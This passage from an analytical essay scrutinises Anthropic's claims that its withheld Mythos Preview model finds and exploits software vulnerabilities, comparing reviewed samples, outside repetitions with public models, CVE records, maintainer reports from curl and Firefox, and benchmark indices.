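Six weeks later, in its update of 22 May, Anthropic reported results from a much larger sample. It said Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Six outside security firms did most of this work, and Anthropic did a small part itself. They found that 1,587 of the 1,752 were real (90.6%) and that 1,094 were both real and of high or critical severity (62.4%). The other 165 reports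 were false positives, and 493 of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them.

This partly answered Lie and Schneier's complaint about the missing false-positive rate. It also showed that the April sample had overstated how often reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings. If reviewers had still agreed exactly with the model 89% of the time, at least 89% of these flaws would have stayed in the top two levels. Even among the real flaws, only 69% did. The gap is large, although the two samples are not perfectly comparable because the 198 reports may have included some that the model rated medium or low.

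### How the projection of 3,900 works

Anthropic said the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code, even if it found nothing more. Anthropic got this figure by applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings, which gives about 3,870. Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094, so the other 2,780 or so are a prediction about the 4,450 findings that nobody had assessed. If reviewers would confirm a share *r* of these unassessed findings as high or critical, the total is 1,094 + 4,450 × *r*.

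| Share of the other 4,450 confirmed | Total high or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 1,980 |
| 40% | about 2,870 |
| 62.4% (Anthropic's assumption) | about 3,870 |
| 80% | about 4,650 |

If Anthropic had picked the 1,752 findings at random, the projection's margin of error would be only about 120 either way. The main uncertainty is whether the assessed findings are typical, and reviewing more findings in the same order wouldn't remove it.

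The projection may be too high if reviewers began with the findings that the model rated critical, because the rest would mostly be ones it rated high. A critical finding still counts towards the total if it is downgraded one level, but a high one does not. The projection could instead be too low if the model overstated the severity of its critical findings more often than that of its high ones.

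April's vaguer claim of "thousands" is probably true. Even if only 21% of the unassessed findings held up, there would be at least 2,000 such flaws, and the May count covers only open-source projects. The figure of "nearly 3,900" is a guess that could easily be wrong by a thousand.

### What the reviewed sample cannot show

Reviewers who check a model's reports learn how often the reported flaws are real, but not how many flaws the model missed. To measure that, a tester has to run the model on software with known flaws that it has not seen before, such as ones the tester planted, and count how many it finds. Defenders need this count because a program in which the model finds nothing may still be unsafe. The sample also left out the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, some of which may be more severe than their ratings suggest.

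A "real" flaw is not always a useful discovery. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines true positives to include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers won't fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. In April, Anthropic had another copy of Mythos Preview screen each report and discard trivial ones before people saw them. If it did the same for the May count, the 90.6% describes only the screened reports, and the model's raw output may have been worse.

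By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, according to the dashboard text quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). It had passed on 1,129 of these without further assessment, including outside review, as it does when maintainers request this. The 90.6% figure may not apply to those 1,129.

Later figures suggest that most of the flaws are real. Anthropic (2026) reports on the current version of the dashboard that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% of them. This total covers every Claude model and every level of severity, so it can't confirm the 62.4% figure. Anthropic also lowered some of its totals that month after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates.

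Anthropic also did not compare the May count with the number of flaws a public model would have found in the same projects on the same budget. Without that comparison, even 3,900 confirmed flaws would not show that Mythos Preview was more dangerous than models already on sale.

In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret, since attackers could use them. For some flaws, it has published a hash, a short code computed from a document, so that anyone can later check that the document existed in that form at the time. But Anthropic also left out how it chose the 1,752 findings. Publishing that would not help an attacker, and it would let outsiders judge the projection now.

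### Questions to ask about an announcement

- What did the model do, and what did people do for it?
- How many attempts did it make, and how many different flaws did the successes use?
- What did the whole search cost, including failed runs and human checking?
- How many reports were false, and did anyone filter them before counting?
- Who reviewed the reports, and how did they choose which ones to review?
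- Which of the software's normal defences were on?
- Which checkpoint did the developer test, and is it the one that partners use?
- How did the best public model do with the same tools and budget?

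## Testing the claim on models anyone can use

People who cannot use a withheld model can still test whether it is more capable than public models by giving those models the developer's published examples. If cheap public models can do the same work as Mythos Preview, Mythos is less special than Anthropic claimed, and withholding it protects people less. Mythos would be no less capable, though, and the test would not directly show what it can do.

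A public model's failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have done too little elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget or further training to bring out a model's best performance.

Testers also have few examples to choose from. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic was keeping over 99% of Mythos's reported discoveries secret until software makers had fixed them. Outsiders could reproduce only a handful of discoveries, all of them repaired flaws that Anthropic had chosen to showcase, and these may not be typical of the rest.

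### AISLE's experiment

The best-known repetition came from the security company AISLE on 8 April, a day after Anthropic's announcement. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE extracted the functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) containing the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw and the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and asked eight models whether the code was secure. Each model got a single query and no tools.

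The FreeBSD flaw is a buffer overflow, one of the oldest and most familiar kinds of software flaw, in which a program copies data into a space without checking that it fits. AISLE told the models that the function handled network data whose length the sender controlled. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words).

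The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it depends on how the code compares two numbers that are very far apart. Of the eight models, only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and it proposed essentially the fix OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 explained part of it. The other six missed most or all of it, and one of them, Qwen3 32B, called the OpenBSD code robust after rating the FreeBSD flaw as critical.

AISLE's prompt also gave the models a strong hint. It asked them to consider how the code's comparisons behaved "with sequence number wraparound", as quoted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission). The flaw lies there, so a person who could write the hint would already have done much of the work of finding it.

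AISLE told the models which of FreeBSD's defences were missing and asked how an attacker might proceed, but did not ask them to build a working exploit. The models gave plausible outlines, but none proposed the method Mythos had used to overcome the main practical obstacle, and AISLE did not test their alternatives. Fort accepted that Mythos may be ahead at this creative step. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was also weak at writing exploits. AISLE's result therefore counts against the idea that only Mythos can recognise such flaws, but provides little evidence about the claim on exploits.

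AISLE also reported an older test, in which it gave more than 25 models a short, harmless program that appears to contain a well-known flaw. Several small models gave the right answer, while many larger and more expensive ones raised a false alarm. GPT-OSS-120b, which had solved the OpenBSD problem, got this one wrong. Fort calls the pattern "jagged", meaning that a model that does well on one security task may do badly on another that looks easier. This weakens Anthropic's claim to a uniquely capable model, but it also means that a small model's success on the FreeBSD flaw is poor evidence of how it would do on the thousands of flaws that Anthropic had not published.

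Fort acknowledged most of these limits. He called the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve if they searched without help, and he did not deny that Mythos was very capable. He mainly concluded that success depends more on the scaffold and the security expertise built into it than on the model.

### Who stood to gain

AISLE sells such a scaffold, so it benefits from that conclusion. The company has since launched a scanner that it says is ten times as cost-efficient as Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* (2026). In June, Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, used AISLE's results on FreeBSD, OpenSSL and curl to advertise that it matched Mythos at finding flaws, though not at writing exploits. Cohere, a Canadian AI model developer, agreed to buy AISLE in October. Fort, who once worked at Anthropic,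 was to become Cohere's vice-president of AI security, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*. Cohere completed the purchase in November, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

AISLE's commercial interest does not make its result false, and it published the prompts and the models' answers. It also has better evidence than the April experiment. In January 2026, its system was credited with discovering all twelve new flaws in a security release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Those flaws were previously unknown, so nobody could have given the models hints about them.

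Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known critics of the Mythos announcement, relied on AISLE's experiment. In the essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he wrote that AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, which overstates what AISLE did. The penetration tester's essay, citing only LinkedIn, reports that Schneier "apparently" advises AISLE. Schneier (2026) praised the company's work in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* without mentioning any such role. The report may be right, but Schneier or AISLE would need to confirm it. If he does advise AISLE, his endorsement is not independent support for its experiment. That would not weaken his complaint that Anthropic left out its error rates, which does not depend on AISLE.

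### What the models said about repaired code

AISLE's first version of the experiment had no control. Every function it took from Anthropic's examples contained a flaw, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored eight out of eight on the yes-or-no question. When a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, the model still reported a flaw.

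On 9 April, AISLE added a larger version of Brower's test. It gave six models the flawed function and the repaired one, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code but also raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 each called the code vulnerable in all six runs, including the three on the repaired code.

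Those three had still described the real flaw correctly, which a program that always answers "vulnerable" could not do. But on the repaired code, the models often wrongly reported that an attacker could bypass the new check with a negative length. The code stores the length as a number that cannot be negative, and a maintainer would have to know or look up that detail to dismiss the report.

The false alarms matter so much because most code has no flaws. Suppose 10 of a program's 1,000 functions contain a flaw, and a model catches all 10. If the model also flags a share *f* of the 990 clean functions, the share of its reports that are real is 10 / (10 + 990 × *f*).

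| Clean functions flagged | False alarms | Total reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495 | 505 | 2% |
| 10% | 99 | 109 | 9% |
| 1% | about 10 | about 20 | about 50% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 11 | about 91% |

The model catches every flaw in all four rows, but if a person needs an hour to check each report, checking takes about 505 hours in the top row and about 20 when the model flags 1% of clean functions. The ratio of false alarms to real flaws rises as flaws get rarer. If only one of the 1,000 functions is flawed, a model that flags 1% of the clean ones produces about ten false alarms for that one flaw.

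AISLE's rate of 12 false alarms in 18 runs would put a model above the top row of the table, with about 660 false alarms and 1.5% of reports real. That estimate is probably too harsh, because a repaired function looks almost the same as the flawed one and is a much harder test than ordinary clean code. The small models' false-alarm rate on a whole program could be far lower, but AISLE's April experiment did not measure it.

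### Models that have to find the function themselves

A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's method to telling a needle from a single straw, whereas Mythos had to search the haystack. To measure how much this matters, the security company Semgrep gave five public models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts per file. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published on 17 April, reports that no model correctly found either flaw.

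Semgrep's detailed scores are less bleak than that summary. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 earned partial credit in two of its eight attempts, and Opus 4.6 identified the right function in seven, but only after reporting something else. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 failed all eight times, while Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function every time but made it the main finding only once.

Semgrep then gave the models only the function with the flaw, still without AISLE's hints. Opus 4.6, which had made no progress on the OpenBSD file, now explained the flaw fully in one of eight attempts and explained two of its three parts in the other seven. The model and the flaw were the same, so the improvement came from not having to search the file. AISLE had already done that search for the models it tested.

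Semgrep's scoring was stricter than AISLE's, which also explains some of the difference. To get full credit on the FreeBSD flaw, a model had to give the size of the overflow or name the limit that determines it, and that limit comes from code outside the function. No model did this even when given the function, although AISLE would probably have accepted many of the answers. Semgrep also counted an answer as a miss if it named a different flaw, even if that flaw was real.

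Eight attempts are too few to rule out a low success rate. A model that finds a flaw once in every 100 attempts has about a 92% chance of missing it in all eight. Anthropic made about a thousand runs in the search that found the OpenBSD flaw, although those runs presumably covered many files.

Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI security tools, got much better results from two of the models Semgrep had used. Each model divided the file into chunks (42 for FreeBSD), and a separate agent examined each one. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three but never found the OpenBSD one. Both models also found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, every time, but only came close on examples from the video software FFmpeg and the security library wolfSSL.

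Semgrep's negative result therefore holds for a simple prompt, but a modest scaffold can change it. Vidoc Security still started each model on the right file, did not report how many false alarms came from the other 41 chunks, and did not attempt any exploits. Its searches cost up to $30 per file. At that price, searching the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, would cost about $1 million. Anyone searching a whole system needs a good way to choose files or a much cheaper model.

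### AISLE's reply with a full scaffold

AISLE chose the cheaper model. Later in April, Fort's *System Over Model* presented a scaffold that goes through every file in a program without anyone pointing it to a function. A model writes a short briefing on each file, looks for flaws, then reviews its findings over several rounds to discard the bad ones.

AISLE tested this scaffold on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, again with six models and three runs each. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired version. Three of them had also been in the earlier test, in which AISLE gave them the function directly. In that test, the three found the flaw in all nine runs and raised four false alarms in nine. With the scaffold, they found it in only six of nine runs, but the reviews cut the false alarms to one.

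This answers Semgrep much better than the first experiment did, though it has gaps. The control counted only false reports of the known flaw, so a run that wrongly flagged ten other harmless functions would still have passed. AISLE also wrote its prompts after the flaw was public and tuned them for memory errors, which include the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

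AISLE then ran the scaffold on the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic reviews. Fort's team used stronger coding assistants to help check the 30 to 40 that looked best, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one new bug. All of AISLE's work for the post cost under $100 in model fees. So a cheap public model can find unknown bugs in important software if people sort through the results. Most of the surviving findings were not checked, so the false-alarm rate for the whole kernel is unknown.

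The experiments gave the models such different starting points that their headline results are hard to compare:

| Experiment | What the models got | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, 8 April | The function, with hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file and a simple prompt | 0 of 40 runs fully right | 0 of 40 runs fully right |
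| Semgrep, one function | The function, without hints | 0 of 40 runs fully right, many partly right | At most 4 of 40 runs fully right |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model split up | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| AISLE, full scaffold | The file, with several rounds of review | 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |

In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher, clearbluejar, repeated AISLE's test on more code by running the published scaffold on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. The two open-weight models in this test were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Gemma 4 31B passed 30 findings as valid. The researcher checked all 30 against the source code and found one real bug, which was not the known flaw. That is about 3% of reports, close to the top row of the base-rate table. GPT-OSS-20b passed 21 findings, none of them the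 known flaw.

Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the right file, Gemma found the flaw all 17 times. GPT-OSS-20b had initially found the flaw but discarded it in review; it kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeat reviews. Anyone who had stopped after one run would have concluded that the models were incapable of the task.

The false alarms were harder to eliminate, so clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the supposed flaw. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to four. In a separate check, the new stage kept the known FreeBSD flaw in all five runs. The improvement supports Fort's view that the scaffold matters a great deal. But a better scaffold might help Mythos too, so the experiment does not show that the model is unimportant.

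Requiring a working exploit is another way to weed out false alarms, as Semgrep pointed out, because an exploit proves that the flaw is real. But this also throws out real flaws that the model cannot exploit. A model that is better at writing exploits can therefore be more useful for finding flaws, even if it notices no more of them. None of the repetitions by AISLE, Semgrep, Vidoc Security or clearbluejar tested this advantage.

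### Rebuilding the model

Some outsiders tried to rebuild the withheld model itself. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own version of the full GPT-2, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI had published the model's design and described its training data. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted public code, collected similar text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and trained the model with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. In their post *OpenGPT-2*, they reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests they tried.

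Outsiders can use a rebuilt model to try new tasks as well as the developer's chosen examples. Rebuilding a model also shows how soon someone else could do the same, which matters when deciding whether to withhold the original. If two graduates could do it in six months, a determined propagandist probably could too. But a rebuilt model can behave differently from the original. Gokaslan and Cohen trained theirs on different text, so its strengths and faults may not have matched GPT-2's.

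The same approach would be much harder with Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not published the model's size, training data or full training method, so an outsider would have to guess how it was built. If the rebuilt model was poor at hacking, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had exaggerated or the builder had missed something. Rebuilding it would also be expensive. METR's investigation at OpenAI used computing worth eight times as much as Gokaslan and Cohen needed to train a model, even though METR was only studying existing models. Training a leading model costs far more than that investigation.

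In practice, outsiders now have to wait for another company to build a similar model. Schneier pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparable to Mythos. This finding challenges Anthropic's comparison more directly than AISLE's experiment does, because the institute tested both models. But comparable results on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. According to the penetration tester's essay, Mythos Preview did far better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8.

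### Rules for a fair repetition

A public model should start with the same information as the withheld one. Anthropic gave Mythos a whole program and a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, and used the model to rank the files by how promising they looked. Nobody who already knows the vulnerability should write the prompts for the public model. A tester can use a different scaffold, but it has to find the right file and function by itself, and the tester should count the cost of the entire search.

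The best time to test whether public models can find a flaw is before its details are public. Anthropic has published hashes for some flaws that software makers have not yet fixed. A tester could run public models on the same programs now, publish a hash of the results, and compare the results with Anthropic's findings once the details come out. Testing early would rule out that a newer model found a flaw because its training data described it.

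The public model also has to be tested on the same task as the developer's model. If the developer claims that its model wrote a working exploit, a public model that only describes the flaw has done just part of that task. It would need to build the exploit in a sealed test environment, against the same defences and with a similar budget. Both models should get enough attempts to estimate a success rate, and the tester should decide what counts as success before seeing any answers.

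Every test should include clean code, mixed in with the flawed code so that the prompt does not reveal which is which. Repaired functions show whether a model understands the flaw, but the tester also needs plenty of ordinary functions to estimate how many false alarms a real search would produce. The tester should count every false alarm, including those about other parts of the code. Since even ordinary code may contain an unknown flaw, someone has to check at least a random sample of the alarms before calling them false.

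Finally, testers should publish their prompts and the models' full answers, including failed runs. Critics could judge AISLE's hints because the company had published its prompts, and clearbluejar's records show which stage of the scaffold lost the FreeBSD flaw. If a transcript would help someone attack software that its maker has not yet repaired, the tester can publish a hash of it immediately and the text after the repair.

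## Checking public records and reports from people with access

If Mythos Preview is as good at finding and exploiting software flaws as Anthropic claims, people without access to it should be able to find public evidence of this. Software makers repair the flaws it finds and list many of them in a public catalogue, organisations with access describe their results, and testers publish scores. This evidence comes from Mythos itself, unlike the experiments with public models. But outsiders don't control how others use the model, and they often see the results late.

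### Counting flaws in the public catalogue

A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and it usually credits whoever reported the flaw. On 15 April 2026, eight days after the announcement, Patrick Garrity of the security data company VulnCheck published *Tracking CVEs Attributed to Anthropic Researchers and Project Glasswing*, based on a search of the whole catalogue for the word "Anthropic". The search found 75 records. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own products and related tools, and the other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them. Garrity could tie only one record explicitly to Project Glasswing, the one for the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw.

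Neither 40 nor one is a good estimate of what Mythos Preview had found by then. The 40 include work by an older model. Garrity's list has 22 Firefox records from 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos. These are probably the same 22 flaws that, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Claude Opus 4.6 found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148.

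The figure of one is too low, because credits usually name people and not the model they used. One record on Garrity's list, for a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, credits only "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic". In May, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found this flaw and built an exploit that could help an attacker run a convincing fake bank website. So at least two of the 40 came from Mythos, but the catalogue alone doesn't show this.

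Disclosure delays matter more, because people who find a flaw conventionally wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. A flaw that Mythos found on 24 February could therefore stay secret until 25 May, and one it found on the day of the announcement until 6 July. Garrity searched the catalogue on 15 April, only 50 days after Anthropic's staff started using the model, so it would have looked nearly empty however many flaws Mythos had found.

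The numbers rose later. By late July, Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) had traced 126 published CVE records to the findings Anthropic announced in May. Anthropic's dashboard shows 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub by 2 November, and some flaws have both. The dashboard totals cover every Claude model since November 2025, so they don't show how many of the flaws Mythos found.

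In June, Schneier thought it weird that almost none of the flaws had been patched. The waiting periods and the time repairs take explained most of that then, but they explain less now. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. There are too few people to check and repair the flaws, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg (2026) recalled in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. A dip in the number of curl reports that month is therefore not evidence about any model.

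Anthropic was also slow to publish. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) noted on 9 June that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit, and that 168 more would reach the limit within a month. By late July, more than 150 were overdue. Anthropic did not update the list until late August.

A CVE record is good evidence that a flaw is real, since someone other than the finder usually has to accept it. It does not show how many attempts or false alarms came before it, or whether another model could have found the same flaw. In April, OpenSSL credited Anthropic with one new flaw that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier, according to Fort. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

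Public records also let outsiders compare Anthropic's severity ratings with those of the people who maintain the software. Among findings that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two levels and maintainers put 51.3% there, according to Garrity. Anthropic had revealed few findings by then, and they may not be typical. Still, the comparison is a useful check on the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws, because the maintainers know the software and don't work for Anthropic.

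The number of records also depends on how each software maker files them. Mozilla attributed 271 fixes in Firefox 150 to Mythos, but its advisory credited Claude in only three CVE records. Mozilla groups flaws reported by its own staff into shared records, so a search of the catalogue would have missed almost all of the 271. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to PPC Land, although SecurityWeek took the small number of CVE records as a sign that many were minor.

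The University of California, Berkeley, runs a public tracker of flaws found by AI systems, based on CVE records. In June, the tracker ranked AISLE first in three of eight categories, including total confirmed flaws, and Anthropic first in one, according to Fort, who runs AISLE's research. Such a ranking favors whoever publishes soonest, and most of Anthropic's findings were still secret in June. The tracker therefore could not compare what the two systems had found, or how much each had found for the same money.

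### What curl's maintainers received

People who receive a model's findings can describe what the catalogue leaves out, such as how many reports were wrong. The most detailed account comes from Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation but was still waiting weeks later. Someone who already had access eventually ran the model on curl and sent Stenberg the report.

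Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with few errors. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing", but added that the model might do much better on other software.

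curl was an unusually hard target. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, and whoever searches last has fewer easy flaws left to find. Epoch AI inferred that the earlier tools had probably found everything Mythos would have. On that reading, the result shows that other tools were already good, but not that Mythos is bad.

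Many flaws remained, however. After Stenberg's post, researchers turned to curl, and its next release on 24 June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever in one release, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). AISLE (2026) had found six of them. One had been in curl since 2001, so it was there when Mythos scanned the code. The Mythos report listed no memory errors, but AISLE's six included three.

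If all 18 flaws were in the code that Mythos scanned, it found one of them. This is rare evidence of how many flaws the model misses, which Anthropic cannot measure by reviewing the flaws the model reported. But it comes from one scan, and Stenberg did not say how much computing power that scan used. Anthropic's own searches used up to a thousand runs on a single project.

The curl project has since received several more batches, which make the comparison harder to sum up:

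| Date (2026) | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Someone with access to Mythos | 5 claimed, 1 accepted (low) |
| May and June | AISLE | 6 accepted |
| By 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing new |
| 24 to 27 August | AISLE | 6 accepted (all low) |
| 15 September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 accepted (high) |
| 5 November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed, 5 accepted (all low) |

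AISLE advertised the August result as six to zero. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, pointed out that Stenberg had published the other tools' failure before AISLE began its search, so nobody could have picked the comparison afterwards. This strengthens the comparison, but nobody matched the budgets, and AISLE's engineers had worked on curl for about a year, while Mythos may have run with little guidance.

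Three weeks later, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw. A malicious server could use it to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though Stenberg thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated high severity. So AISLE has clearly found more flaws, but Anthropic found the most serious one. Tong used OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source software. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg did not think Anthropic had officially said which model the service runs, so it isn't clear whether Mythos found the flaw.

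The November batch also helps explain why Anthropic and its critics quote such different error rates. curl accepted five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, or 11%. Another 36 described ordinary bugs, three described no real fault, and one suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. A reviewer who checked only whether each report described a real fault would have approved 41, or 91%. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with the result in May.

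### Firefox and the Glasswing partners

Mozilla, by contrast, made 271 fixes in Firefox 150 with Mythos's help, over ten times as many as it had made with Opus 4.6's help two versions earlier. According to The Decoder, Mozilla fixed 423 security problems in April. The previous monthly record was 76, set in March.

Mozilla has little apparent reason to invent 180 serious flaws in its own browser, but its account is weaker evidence of how much the model contributed to finding them. Mozilla wrote that its early attempts with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false positives, and that scaffolds which can test a suspected flaw had "completely changed this". Mythos also accounted for about a third of the 111 other bugs that Mozilla's staff found that month, and some of the rest came from the same scaffold without Mythos. To measure how much Mythos contributed, Mozilla would have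 to run the scaffold with Mythos and with another model, on the same code and at the same cost.

Firefox is also much larger than curl, with many millions of lines of code compared with about 176,000. The person who scanned curl sent one report, whereas Mozilla's engineers built a system around the model and could keep improving it. Both projects had used other AI tools first, so earlier scanning alone can't explain why Firefox got 271 fixes and curl got one.

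Other partners also gave favourable reports. According to Anthropic's May update, Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its staff thought the false-positive rate was better than that of human testers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said it had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks, but it credited leading models in general, including OpenAI's.

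These companies sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about attacks. They also depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos, and a partner that found little would have had less reason to announce it. But admitting to hundreds of serious flaws in their own systems is embarrassing. I expect these interests to have more effect on which results partners publish and whom they credit than on the number of flaws they fixed.

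### Epoch AI's combined score

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because every model gets the same tasks. In June, Epoch AI combined roughly fifteen tests into an index that puts the scores on a common scale, since few models have taken all of them. It then drew a trend line through the results since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the line each model was.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend line, but the size of that lead is quite uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Both estimates use the same trend line, so an error in the line would move them in the same direction. For this reason, the overlap between the intervals doesn't mean the two models might be level.

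Several of the tests first used to compare Mythos with GPT-5.5 hid some of the difference between them, because both models scored close to the maximum. The newer ExploitBench and ExploitGym left more room for higher scores. ExploitBench gives partial credit, with 16 steps leading up to full control of Chrome's V8 engine. ExploitGym counts only complete successes, which its makers estimated are possible for 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the full set but about 27% of the flaws estimated to be exploitable.

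XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos, tested it on attacks against websites and called it a "significant step up over all existing models". XBOW reported its results as odds, meaning successes divided by failures, which can make a gap between models look larger. For example, an increase in success rate from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4 to 9. Epoch AI converted the odds back into success rates but couldn't confirm further details of the test with XBOW.

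The index is also only partly independent, because Epoch AI calculated it using many scores from developers' own documents. Anthropic built one of the tests on which Mythos gained most, and supplied Mythos's score of 100% on it. A developer that ran its own model with better tools than its rivals used would raise its model's ranking, and averaging many tests would not remove that advantage.

Even so, the evidence for a jump in writing exploits is strong, because several tests by different makers show it. Epoch AI drew no such conclusion about finding flaws. It knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code on which models could still score much higher, so it counted CVE records from 21 large organisations instead. Records of high or critical severity were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

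The 262% rise means about 3.6 times as many flaws, but Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them. If the organisations spent four times as much on searching, an older model that found flaws at a constant cost could have produced the same rise. If they spent only twice as much, they must have found flaws more cheaply, thanks to a better model or better scaffolds. Epoch AI did not have the spending figures, so it could not tell which had happened.

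Schneier went further in June and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Epoch AI thought Mythos probably raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better than earlier models. The maintainers' ratings show that Claude still overstates severity, but not whether older models were worse.

### After similar models went on sale

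Epoch AI said GPT-5.5 was clearly worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. If that is right, the sale of GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe doesn't show that the fears about Mythos were exaggerated. Some people had argued that it did, because they considered the two models equally capable.

Attack data from the first half of 2026 showed no sharp rise in exploitation. Garrity counted 495 vulnerabilities newly known to have been exploited, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVE records grew by 45%. Combining VulnCheck's data with Berkeley's, Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which was close to the rate for all flaws. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that most attackers who used AI were adding it to their existing methods rather than handing over whole attacks to it.

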